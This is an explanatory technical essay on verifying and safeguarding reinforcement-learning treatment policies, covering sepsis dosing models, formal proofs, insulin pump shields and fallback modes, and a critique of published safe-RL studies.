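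Target trial emulation does not remove confounding. Fu (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, notes that researchers still have to measure confounders and adjust for them, and Hansford and colleagues note that measurement error also remains a problem. Researchers also do not always follow the method. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, a systematic review, found that 38% of 47 emulation studies had not specified the protocol of the trial they were emulating.

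Spear and colleagues found no sepsis policy study that used the target trial framework, although it would expose a problem in the standard set-up. Its 18 steps begin 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and end 48 hours after it. No doctor could start a sepsis policy a day before the patient had sepsis, and a patient who died during that day would not be in the data. A target trial would start at onset, which would remove this immortal time. The data would still lack whatever doctors noticed at the bedside but did not record, and only randomisation can balance those factors.

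## Formal proofs about a policy on a patient model

A formal proof establishes what would happen to any patient described by a given patient model under a particular policy, without the sampling error that affects every estimate from past records. The proven property holds for real patients if they respond to treatment as the model assumes. The proof is not evidence for that assumption, so the model needs separate justification.

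### Probabilistic model checking

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the exact probability that a random process will reach a given state, such as death. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates the input to this calculation with a toy model of four states: a start, an intermediate stage, survival and death.

| State | Action | What happens next |
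|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 30% survive, 70% move to the intermediate stage |
| Start | B | 40% move to the intermediate stage, 60% die |
| Intermediate | A | 80% survive, 20% die |

The probability of eventual survival is 1 in the survival state and 0 in the death state. In any other state, it is the average over the possible next states. From the intermediate stage it is 0.8. From the start, action A gives

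0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86,

and action B gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A model checker writes one such equation for each state and solves them all together, which also works when patients can return to earlier states. It can find the highest and lowest values over all possible policies, here 0.86 and 0.32, without trying each policy in turn.

Users write questions in a formal language called probabilistic computation tree logic. With the operator "eventually", they can ask whether at least 85% of patients survive, which is true under action A. The operator "until" lets them also set conditions on what happens before the outcome. For example, the probability of surviving without passing through the intermediate stage is 0.3.

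Now suppose we know only that the 80% figure lies somewhere between 70% and 90%, roughly the uncertainty left after observing 60 patients. Survival under action A then lies between 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93. Action A is still better than action B, whose range is 0.28 to 0.36, but we can no longer prove that at least 85% of patients survive. Small uncertainties also build up over a long course of treatment. If 99% of patients survive each of 18 steps, 83% survive them all. If the survival rate per step could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 76% to 91%.

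### The COOL-MC sepsis study

The tool COOL-MC connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. Gross applied it to ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built from the records of about 17,000 patients. They used the data processing that Komorowski and colleagues had developed for the AI Clinician. The model's 717 states are 716 groups of similar patients and a starting state that distributes new arrivals among them. The actions are again 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the outcome is survival at 90 days.

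In the patient model, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.8751 under the best.

Gross also found that under every policy, at least 44% of patients enter a state in the worst quarter for organ failure, and at least 5% die without ever entering one. Gross describes severe organ dysfunction as largely unavoidable. But some patients presumably have it on admission, so the 44% does not measure only deterioration that treatment cannot prevent.

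Gross then trained a neural network that reached 0.8751, the highest value possible. The network learned to copy the best policy for the model, which Storm had already computed. During 25,000 further training episodes, a shield, a component that replaces unacceptable actions, replaced any non-optimal choice with an optimal one. The score therefore shows that the network successfully copied Storm's policy, not that it discovered the policy independently.

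Gross contrasts these exact probabilities with off-policy estimates, which vary from sample to sample. But the table of transition frequencies still contains sampling error, because the records have fewer than 20 observations, on average, for each action in each state. Suppose all 25 actions in one state are equally good, with 80% survival, and the table contains 16 patients for each. By chance, the most successful of the 25 groups would show about 97% survival, and the model checker would use that figure to compute the best policy. Designers can reduce this error by excluding rare actions but cannot eliminate it. Mortality under clinicians' care in the AI Clinician's version of these records was about 22.5%, so a survival probability of 0.8751 would mean about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients, a gain that past sepsis trials give little reason to expect.

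Hidden confounding also carries over into the table. If it makes a helpful drug look harmful, a model checker could correctly prove that, according to the table, nobody should receive the drug.

The study was more informative about how the trained policy chooses doses. Gross shuffled each of the network's 47 input measurements across the states, one at a time, and recorded how much the chosen doses changed. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The network also had only 716 fixed state descriptions to distinguish, and the previous dose may just have happened to separate them well. In either case, the policy could fail in a hospital where clinicians dose differently, and its survival score did not reflect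 this risk.

The policy also gives the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors in 20.4% of states. The AI Clinician, which came from the same database, tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. The two results are not directly comparable, because a share of states is not a share of patients, but they suggest that the "best" policy may depend on how researchers build the table.

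Gross repeats a warning from Choudhary and colleagues against drawing conclusions from the benchmark to guide medical practice. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and grouping patients into 716 states discards clinical detail.

The same tool may be more useful where the model is easier to justify. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used it to check a learned policy for ordering platelets, which expire within about five days. The probability of running out within 200 steps was 2.9%. A blood bank knows how its stock ages and what it has ordered, so the main uncertainty in such a model is future demand.

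### Formal, probabilistic, single-step and multi-step guarantees

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies guarantees in two ways. A *formal* guarantee holds for every case in a stated set, while a *probabilistic* one allows a limited chance of failure. A *single-step* guarantee covers one decision, while a *multi-step* one covers a sequence of decisions, including how each changes the situation for the next. The invented examples in this section concern insulin, which lowers blood glucose. A blood glucose level below 70 mg/dL can cause loss of consciousness.

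| | One decision | A whole night |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The policy never gives insulin when the reading is below 70 mg/dL | Glucose stays above 70 mg/dL from every starting level between 120 and 160 mg/dL |
| Probabilistic | Despite random sensor errors, the policy gives insulin below 70 mg/dL at most once in 1,000 decisions | Glucose stays above 70 mg/dL on at least 99% of nights |

Gross's result falls between these categories, because it is an exact calculation about a random process.

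A single-step check needs no patient model. The user defines a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a solver looks for an input that produces a forbidden output. If it finds one, developers can investigate that specific failure. If it proves that none exists, the policy never produces a forbidden output on the defined inputs. In the worst case, the solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the neural network.

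Faster methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every output, but the range may be too wide. Suppose a network's doses for readings between 60 and 70 mg/dL actually run from 0 to 0.1 units, but the method can show only that they lie between 0 and 0.4. If the forbidden doses start at 0.3, the check is inconclusive. The method then splits the readings into smaller intervals, such as 60–65 and 65–70, and repeats the calculation for each.

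Accepting a small error can save a lot of time. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead an aircraft collision-avoidance policy to act unsafely. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds to find 90.5% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%.

A policy can pass every single-step check and still cause harm over several hours. Insulin's effect peaks about two hours after infusion and can last for seven, so small doses that are each acceptable can add up to a dangerous one. Most of the methods also assume that a policy depends only on its current input and has a fairly simple network structure. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the networks behind language models, among the open problems, so these methods largely cannot verify a treatment policy such as the colon cancer model.

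Single-step checks can also apply to the model that a policy relies on. An *artificial pancreas* measures glucose and delivers insulin in a closed loop, often using a prediction of future glucose. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) wrote physiological requirements for a neural network that makes this prediction, such as that insulin must lower the predicted glucose and a meal must raise it. They used formal verification to check the network against these requirements. Even an accurate network can violate them. People often inject insulin just before eating, so records may show glucose rising after a dose, and a network trained on them may learn that insulin raises glucose. A controller that relied on this network could respond to low glucose by giving more insulin.

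### Reachability, barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A multi-step proof needs equations for the patient as well as the policy. Consider an invented drug infusion that adds 1.5 mg/L to the blood concentration c each hour, while the body removes the drug at a rate k:

dc/dt = 1.5 − kc.

Patients start with a drug concentration of 10 mg/L or less, and 20 mg/L is toxic. If the elimination rate constant k is 0.1 per hour, the concentration settles at 15 mg/L, where elimination balances the infusion.

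*Reachability analysis* calculates a set that contains every state the patient could reach. The policy is safe if this set never overlaps the unsafe states. Suppose patients start between 5 and 10 mg/L and k lies between 0.09 and 0.12. If each hour is one step, the concentration after an hour is at least 5 − 0.6 + 1.5 = 5.9 and at most 10 − 0.9 + 1.5 = 10.6. After two hours, the range is 6.7 to 11.1. The upper end keeps rising towards 16.7 but never reaches 20. The infusion is therefore safe for every patient covered by these assumptions, whereas a simulation would test only the values someone chose.

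With many interacting variables, the calculated set also includes combinations of values that no patient could reach, and this excess tends to grow at every step. If the set overlaps the unsafe region, the policy may be unsafe or the calculation may be too crude.

A *barrier certificate* avoids following patients through time. It is a function B that separates the states patients can reach from the unsafe ones. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) gives three conditions:

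- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- dB/dt < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

A patient who starts with B at or below zero cannot reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise past zero and it is always falling there. For the infusion, B(c) = c − 18 works when k is 0.1. B is −8 or lower at the starting concentrations and 2 or higher at toxic ones, and at 18 mg/L the concentration is falling by 0.3 mg/L an hour. The same certificate works for any k above 1.5/18, or about 0.083. If a patient's kidneys are failing and k is 0.05, the certificate no longer applies, and the concentration would climb towards 30 mg/L.

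Failing to find a certificate does not show that a policy is dangerous, as *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out. For example, when k is 0.1, the patient is safe, but B(c) = c − 14 violates the third condition because the concentration is still rising at 14 mg/L.

A *Lyapunov function* shows that treatment reaches its target. The classic conditions, which *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) sets out before loosening them, are that V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that V always decreases away from the target. For the infusion with k at 0.1, the function V(c) = (c − 15)² qualifies, because

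dV/dt = 2(c − 15)(1.5 − 0.1c) = −0.2(c − 15)².

The concentration therefore always moves towards 15 mg/L. A patient who starts at a toxic level could still be harmed before reaching it. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* gives a looser version that allows a target region instead of a single point, which suits glucose because a range of levels is acceptable.

These conditions also apply when a neural network chooses the treatment. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) uses them to certify such controllers. Finding a suitable B for a complicated system is difficult, so researchers sometimes train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. They must then prove that this network satisfies the conditions in every relevant state. Marzari and colleagues note that this moves the work of verification to the certificate rather than eliminating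 it.

### Proofs and searches on insulin controllers

Insulin control suits these methods because physiologists have written equations for how glucose responds to insulin. In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) analysed a controller that switches between five insulin rates as the sensor reading crosses set thresholds. The controller follows simple rules and is not a learned policy. They tested it on a patient model by Dalla Man and colleagues, which uses ten equations to track glucose and insulin around the body.

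The scenario was a 12-hour night after a meal with 50–90 g of carbohydrate. The patient started at 120–160 mg/dL, and the sensor could be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction, in any pattern. Glucose had to stay between 70 and 300 mg/dL throughout, and between 70 and 180 mg/dL for the last two hours. Chen and colleagues modified the reachability tool Flow* to handle the frequent switches between insulin rates, and report that each verification run finished in less than half an hour.

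The analysis covers every combination of meal size, starting level and sensor error within those limits, but for only one published set of patient parameters. The model leaves out exercise, prolonged fasting and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. A faulty sensor could also be wrong by much more than 10 mg/dL. Chen and colleagues replaced the equations for digesting a meal with a simpler curve to make the calculation manageable. They did not prove that the curve covers everything the original equations allow, arguing that those equations only approximate error-prone laboratory measurements. This is a sensible engineering judgement, but it means the proof applies to the simplified model.

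*Falsification* uses a patient model to search for failures, but it cannot prove that none exist. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier test of a standard type of feedback controller, in which the search found violations of three of about six requirements. It found no violations of the other three, which prohibited prolonged high or low glucose.

Because falsification only runs simulations, it can test a device's actual software. *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control* examined a controller that turns off an insulin pump when it predicts low glucose. An earlier prototype had done well in clinical trials, but the search found patterns of sensor noise that made the software predict inaccurately and fail to stop or restart the pump appropriately. It found no case where the software ordered excess insulin while glucose was already low. The noise patterns may be unrealistic,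 so the researchers wanted to repeat the search with more typical sensor errors.

Neural networks can replace the patient equations. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan trained networks to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead from the previous three hours of glucose and insulin. One network predicts the average, and others predict upper and lower bounds that glucose should rarely cross. An optimiser then looks for insulin doses that keep the predicted average near a target and the predicted bounds within safe limits. The optimiser represents the networks exactly, using linear constraints and binary variables.

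This method places limits on predicted glucose extremes, which are hard to learn because extreme readings are rare. It does not prove that glucose stays in range. If no dose satisfies all the constraints, the controller drops some of them, and if that fails, it returns to a preset rate or stops insulin.

Dutta and colleagues tested the method in simulation, and the results depended heavily on the patient model. Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 93% of the time for virtual patients based on the Dalla Man equations, but only 69% of the time for those based on clinical data. In the clinical simulations, a second neural network trained on the same data simulated the patient. They acknowledge that this could make the controller look better than it is, because its predictions and the simulated patient come from the same data. It could also make the controller look worse by adding noise.

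### A proof for any number of doses

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, prove a limit that holds for an unlimited number of doses. Their neural network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. In their model, the blood concentration after a dose rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, so the network must satisfy

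current concentration + (peak rise per mg × dose) ≤ safe limit.

This single-step condition is enough for a multi-step guarantee because the network gives each dose only after the previous one has peaked. Whatever remains from earlier doses is already falling, so the new peak cannot push the total above the limit. The same reasoning applies to every later dose.

For example, suppose the body absorbs a drug at a rate of 1 per hour, eliminates it at 0.1 per hour, and has a distribution volume of 50 litres. The concentration from each dose peaks after about 2.6 hours, and each mg raises the peak by about 0.0155 mg/L. If the current concentration is 6 mg/L and the limit is 20 mg/L, the largest acceptable dose is 14/0.0155, or about 900 mg.

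Sirman and colleagues used a neural-network solver to check the condition across whole ranges of concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They then used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the condition keeps the total concentration safe. The proof assistant accepts the solver's answer without checking it, so an error in the solver could invalidate the result. The theorem as stated adds up only the doses given, not any drug already in the blood at the start, although the same reasoning should extend to it.

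The assumptions about the patient are a larger concern. If the elimination rate in the example falls to 0.05 after the calculation, the 900 mg dose raises the concentration to about 20.5 mg/L, above the limit. Failing kidneys eliminate vancomycin more slowly, so the guarantee is weakest for the patients an overdose would harm most. The model also describes oral doses, whereas hospitals treat severe infections with intravenous vancomycin because the gut absorbs very little of the drug.

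The guarantee covers only overdosing. A network that gave no vancomycin would satisfy the limit while leaving the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on data from simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections, since they wanted only to show that a network could meet the specification.

### When a patient model deserves belief

To judge a treatment policy, a patient model has to predict how the outcome would change if the dose changed. Accurate prediction alone doesn't make the model credible. Dutta and colleagues found that networks trained to predict glucose five minutes ahead were accurate but useless, because they repeated the current reading.

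The best-known patient model to win regulatory acceptance is the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, which uses the Dalla Man equations. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted tests on the simulator as a substitute for the animal trials that developers of insulin algorithms had previously run before testing on people. The simulator had 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), with different parameters to represent the variation between people.

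The equations drew on experiments in which researchers gave people meals containing chemically labelled glucose and tracked it through the body. This gives the model a firmer basis than a table of past treatments would, because the equations do not depend on why doctors chose particular doses. The simulator also only had to be better than animal tests, which use a few diabetic animals that cannot represent the range of human responses to insulin.

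The FDA accepted the simulator only for preclinical testing, so a successful algorithm still has to go through trials in people. Simulated trials typically use a fixed schedule of meals and measure average performance across virtual patients. Chen and colleagues point out that these trials are not mainly intended to test whether the control loop is correct. A formal proof or a search for failures may depend on extreme conditions in which nobody has compared the model with real patients. The accepted model also left out glucagon and the effects of fasting and exercise, which later versions added.

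A model that represents a population well may not fit a particular patient. The Dalla Man model has more than 40 parameters for each person, and some may change over time. Dutta and colleagues note that most patients' data consist of noisy glucose readings and insulin logs, which makes the parameters hard to estimate. A proof about a virtual patient therefore may not hold for the real patient wearing the pump.

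In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging whether a computer model is credible enough for a particular decision about a medical device. Developers first state the question they want to answer and the model's *context of use*, the specific role the model will play. They then assess the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much it influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence they need that the model is credible.

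The standard asks for evidence of verification and validation. Verifying a model means checking that the software solves the equations correctly, and validating it means comparing its predictions with real measurements. Developers also have to consider how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results, and whether the validation conditions resemble those in which they will use the model. The standard sets no universal threshold for accuracy, so developers have to justify how much is enough.

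The FDA's non-binding guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, finalised in 2023, builds on this approach. It distinguishes calibration, which compares a model with the data used to fit it, from validation against independent data. It covers models based on physical or physiological mechanisms, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. This scope includes the Dalla Man equations but excludes a neural network that stands in for a patient. A table of frequencies counted from records would also be hard to include.

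A model can be credible for one use and not for another. When developers use the UVA/Padova simulator to decide whether an insulin algorithm is ready for a closely supervised trial, the trial staff can measure glucose every few minutes and intervene if the model is wrong. If a hospital used the ICU-Sepsis table as its only evidence for treating patients, the model would have far more influence, and a mistake could be fatal.

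A proof that covers a range of patients depends less on an exact model. The barrier certificate for the invented infusion holds whenever the elimination rate is above 0.083 per hour. Staff could estimate a patient's rate from a few blood samples and stop the infusion if it fell below that value. They have no similar bedside check for the ICU-Sepsis table, because its only outcome is survival at 90 days.

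## Hard limits on what a policy may do

Some safety rules apply during treatment, whatever the policy recommends, such as stopping an infusion when a patient's elimination rate falls too low. Developers can also build safety rules into a policy while it is learning. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, limit the average number of violations, or add a shield that blocks forbidden actions. Only a shield can rule out forbidden actions in every case, and only if its inputs are correct.

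### Penalties, constraints and shields

A *penalty* is a deduction from the outcome score. Suppose an insulin policy gains one point for every hour that glucose is in range and loses 20 points each time glucose falls too low. A more aggressive policy that adds 30 hours in range and causes one extra low would score 10 points more, so the algorithm would select it. A penalty of 40 would reverse that choice, but a very large penalty could produce a policy that withholds insulin altogether. No penalty, however large, guarantees a limit on the number of violations. Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with penalties of this kind.

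A *constraint* limits the expected violations directly:

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total violations] ≤ d.

Many algorithms do this by automatically adjusting a penalty, raising it while violations exceed d. The constraint gives more protection when d is smaller. If d is 0.05 violations per patient, at most 5% of patients can have any violation, because each affected patient adds at least one to the total. If d is 1, every patient could have one.

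The average also covers only patients like those in training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight constraint-based algorithms on simulated people with diabetes, training each policy on one virtual patient and then testing it on nine others. With the training patient, seven algorithms kept glucose in range more than 80% of the time and kept a standard risk score below 5. With the new patients, none of the seven met either target, and time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. Training on a single patient is a severe test, and more varied training would probably narrow the gap.

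A *shield* checks each action just before it takes effect. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) applied one to drug choices in type 2 diabetes, using records of 1.3 million clinic visits in Singapore. At each visit, the policy could keep, raise or lower the current doses, or start one of ten kinds of drug. Four rules removed options, such as starting metformin when the kidneys were working very poorly, and the policy took the remaining option with the highest estimated value. The shield therefore prevents the policy from breaking these rules, whichever learning method is used. Without it, policies trained with an older method broke them in 6–12% of the visits to which they applied, and policies trained with conservative Q-learning did so in 0.3–1.3%.

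The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. The metformin rule blocks *starting* the drug, but if a patient already takes it and their kidney function then drops below the threshold, the policy can still keep or even raise the dose. Leaving treatment unchanged was the most common choice in the records, at 64% of visits.

### Why the current reading is not enough

Suppose a person's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 100, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The correction dose is

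(180 − 100)/50 = 1.6 units.

If the policy checks again ten minutes later, before the insulin has acted, glucose will still be about 180 mg/dL, and the policy will give another 1.6 units. After a third check it will give 1.6 more. The total of 4.8 units would lower glucose by 240 mg/dL, which is more than the starting level, so the person would become dangerously ill well before all the insulin had acted. This is called *insulin stacking*. A shield with rules such as "no insulin below 70 mg/dL" and "no single dose above 2 units" would have allowed all three doses.

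*Insulin on board* is insulin the person has received that has not yet acted. Subtracting it from the calculated dose solves the problem here, because the second dose becomes 1.6 − 1.6 = 0.

A shield can use the same quantity to look ahead. Let G be the current glucose and I the insulin on board. Once all that insulin has acted, glucose will be G − 50I, so the shield requires

G − 50I ≥ 70.

If this condition holds now and the pump gives no more insulin, it will continue to hold, because each unit that acts lowers G by 50 and I by 1, which leaves G − 50I unchanged. The states that satisfy the condition therefore form a *control-invariant set*, a set from which safety can always be maintained. Proofs about patient models use the same idea.

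With glucose at 180 and no insulin on board, the shield allows up to 2.2 units. After a dose of 1.6, it allows another 0.6. A person at 180 with 4.8 units on board is already outside the safe set and needs sugar, because withholding insulin will not prevent the low.

The condition assumes that one unit always lowers glucose by 50 and that nothing else lowers it. If exercise increased the effect to 80 per unit, a dose of 1.6 units would lower the person's glucose from 180 to 52.

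### Shields that use forecasts

People differ in how they respond to insulin, so Kwon and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that forecasts an individual's glucose over the next two hours for each candidate dose. The shield discourages any dose with a forecast below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the true limit of 70.

If the forecast is too high by more than the margin with probability at most α, then glucose will provably stay above 70 for those two hours with probability at least 1 − α. But if α is 5% and errors in separate two-hour periods are independent, the guaranteed chance of staying above 70 for a whole day is only 0.95¹², or 54%.

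The tested shield is also less strict than the one in the theorem, because it makes a risky dose less likely but doesn't rule it out. When glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield stops forecasting and leaves the decision to the policy, because small forecasting errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and calls for sugar.

In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the eight algorithms and made almost no difference for the other two. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often did worse than no shield, because rules that were reasonable individually combined to make glucose swing up and down. It responded to high glucose with insulin doses large enough to cause a low, then recommended food to correct the low, which sent glucose back up.

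These results come from a simulator, and the forecasting network learned from the same simulator's data. The network's average error was under 3 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

### Limits and fallback modes in marketed pumps

Commercial insulin pumps use several limits at once. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's user guide for the t:slim X2 pump, its Control-IQ software predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the *basal* insulin, the steady background supply. In the standard mode, it reduces the basal rate if predicted glucose is 112.5 mg/dL or less and stops basal insulin at 70 or less. If predicted glucose is 160 or more, it raises the rate, up to a maximum that depends partly on how much previously delivered insulin is still active.

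If the prediction reaches 180, the pump can also give a correction dose of up to 6 units. To avoid stacking, it waits at least an hour after any other dose, including an earlier correction. According to Cambridge University Hospitals, the pump gives only 60% of the calculated correction. For the person in the example, with a predicted glucose of 180, no insulin on board and the pump's target of 110, the full correction would be 1.4 units and the pump would give 0.84.

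These limits apply only to automatic delivery. The user can still give a dose by hand while the pump has stopped basal insulin, and according to the guide, the software can't prevent every episode of low blood sugar.

A pump also needs a *fallback mode*, a simpler way of operating when it detects a fault, most commonly a lost sensor signal. ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, compared the systems on the market in July 2026.

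| System | When sensor data stop | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a basal rate set by the algorithm, without adjusting it to glucose | Switches to manual mode unless the user enters a blood glucose reading in time |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives a basal rate set by the algorithm, without adjusting it to glucose | Stays in this mode until data return |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | After 20 minutes, returns to the user's programmed basal rates | Stays in manual mode until data return |
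| twiist | After 15 minutes without data, returns to programmed basal rates within the next 30 | Stays in manual mode until data return |
| iLet | Asks for finger-prick readings and continues automatic dosing | Stops delivering insulin after 72 hours, until the sensor reconnects |

No fallback mode is safe indefinitely. Giving insulin at a fixed rate risks low blood sugar if the person needs less than usual, while giving none can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in someone with type 1 diabetes.

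### A faulty sensor

A missing signal is easier to detect than a wrong one. Tandem Diabetes Care warns that hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell anaemia, makes the sensor read too high. Suppose true glucose is 100 mg/dL but the sensor reads 180. A dose of 1.6 units, which lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL, satisfies the condition on insulin on board because 180 − 80 = 100. The shield would have applied its rule correctly, but true glucose would fall to 20 mg/dL, which is life-threatening. Tandem tells people taking hydroxyurea not to use Control-IQ, but this protects only users who read and follow the warning.

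A cap that doesn't depend on the sensor, such as the 6-unit maximum, would still work. But it has to suit people with very different needs, and 6 units would lower glucose by 300 mg/dL in the person from the example.

A sensor that reads too low causes the opposite problem, because the pump withholds insulin the person needs. Basal-IQ, another Tandem feature, reduces this harm by limiting how long it suspends insulin. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for Basal-IQ, it stops insulin when it predicts glucose below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes or detects a level below 70, and it resumes delivery after 120 minutes of suspension within any 150-minute period. This limit could also restart insulin during a real low. An independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test, can show whether the low reading is real.

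### A rule that is wrong for some patients

Even with accurate inputs, a rule can be right for most patients and wrong for a few. One rule in the Singapore study forbids starting a sulphonylurea, a type of drug that can cause low glucose, in patients over 70. Clinicians broke this rule in 1.9% of the visits to which it applied. Some of those prescriptions may have been mistakes and others sensible exceptions, for example for a patient who could not tolerate the alternatives, but the shield would block them all.

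Blocking a drug that a patient needs matters little if the software only advises a doctor, who can still prescribe it. In a closed-loop system, the patient goes without the treatment. Designers can reserve absolute blocks for actions that are never right and ask for confirmation of other restricted actions, but a rule that someone can override no longer guarantees that the action won't happen.

### Unfamiliar patients and handing back control

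Designers cannot write a rule for every unusual patient, so a *monitor* compares each patient with the training records and returns control to a person when too few records are similar. For example, it can estimate the density of recorded cases around the patient's current state and warn if the density falls below a threshold.

The threshold is hard to choose. If 5% of ordinary situations fall below it and warnings at different steps are independent, about 60% of ordinary patients would trigger at least one warning over 18 four-hour steps (1 − 0.95¹⁸). In practice, the warnings would probably cluster in fewer patients. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar patients. No threshold would catch a patient whose only unusual feature is unrecorded, such as undiagnosed heart failure.

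Handing control back to a person can be dangerous, because it happens when something has gone wrong and that person may not have been paying attention. The FDA's guidance on such devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), defines the term *complacency*, according to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy. The term means that people monitor a device less closely because they trust it.

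The person may also lack information they need. While Control-IQ is on, the t:slim X2 displays the amount of insulin on board but not how long it will remain active, and it does not sound or vibrate when an automatic correction begins. Programmed basal rates can also be out of date. Suppose the programmed rate is 1 unit an hour, but the software has been giving 0.4 because the person is ill and eating little. When the pump returns to manual mode, it delivers an extra 0.6 units an hour. If one unit still lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, each hour of this extra delivery would eventually lower it by 30 mg/dL.

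The iLet has no manual mode. Users describe a meal as "usual", "more" or "less" instead of counting carbohydrates, and they cannot give themselves a dose through the pump. ADCES therefore considers a backup plan vital in case the sensor is unavailable for more than 72 hours. The pump displays its recent daily doses, which can help users work out injections, but someone who has relied on automatic dosing for years may be out of practice at calculating doses.

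### Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning

Another approach is to keep a policy away from unfamiliar situations while it learns. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) does this for fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. It uses 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV database, and rewards the policy for a low organ-failure score.

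The method has two kinds of constraint. The *guardian* limits how often the policy reaches combinations of patient state and dose that are rare in the records. Under conservative Q-learning, a series of common doses can still lead to a rare state. The safety constraints limit how often blood oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

Both constrain expected totals, so they allow some violations. Yan and colleagues say their method differs from a shield because their method restricts the policy during training instead of correcting its actions during treatment. They call real-time correction infeasible in medicine, although insulin pumps already do it.

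Yan and colleagues' conference slides describe the guardian as a learned control-invariant set that holds with a certain probability. But fitting a region around past data doesn't establish that a safe action exists at every point in it. The data also include the states of patients who were about to die. The urine rule has exceptions too, since a patient on long-term dialysis may produce almost no urine, and extra fluid would not change that.

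The main theorem states that, with high probability, a policy that meets slightly tightened constraints in the learned patient model is also safe in reality and close to the best policy the data can support. It assumes that:

- the records contain enough examples throughout the familiar region, and nearby states have similar probabilities
- the fitted region is flexible enough and its settings are suitable
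- the reward and safety measures are known exactly (an extended version relaxes this)
- the policy stays in the familiar region for a chosen number of steps, and errors after that are small

The argument that the policy will also stay in the familiar region with real patients is partly heuristic, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also used a simpler approximation of the guardian's mathematical form.

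The May 2025 preprint has a further problem. Its formula for the guardian's sample size is

N > √( ln(1/δ) / 2g ),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure and g is a small tolerance. The inequality derived in the proof instead requires

N > ln(1/δ) / 2g².

With 95% confidence and g at 0.01, the first formula requires 13 recorded state–dose pairs and the second about 15,000. The database is large enough for either, but the proof requires independent readings, and repeated readings from one patient are not independent. The proof also wrongly assumes that a region with a smaller volume must lie inside a larger one.

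The main result is a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, from 6.32% under clinicians to 1.38% under the new policy. No patient received treatment under the policy. The researchers took starting states from real patients, let the policy choose doses, and predicted each next state from the most similar cases in the records. The mortality estimate for the policy is the share of these simulated patients who reached a "dead" state within about three days. The policy also trained in a simulator of the same type, so it could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

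The simulator inherits any confounding in the records, and the choice of variables probably adds more. The simulator's 13 patient features include oxygen levels, urine output and age, but not blood pressure, the main measurement clinicians use when adjusting vasopressors. The policy and the simulator that evaluates it may therefore be unable to distinguish between two patients with very different blood pressures.

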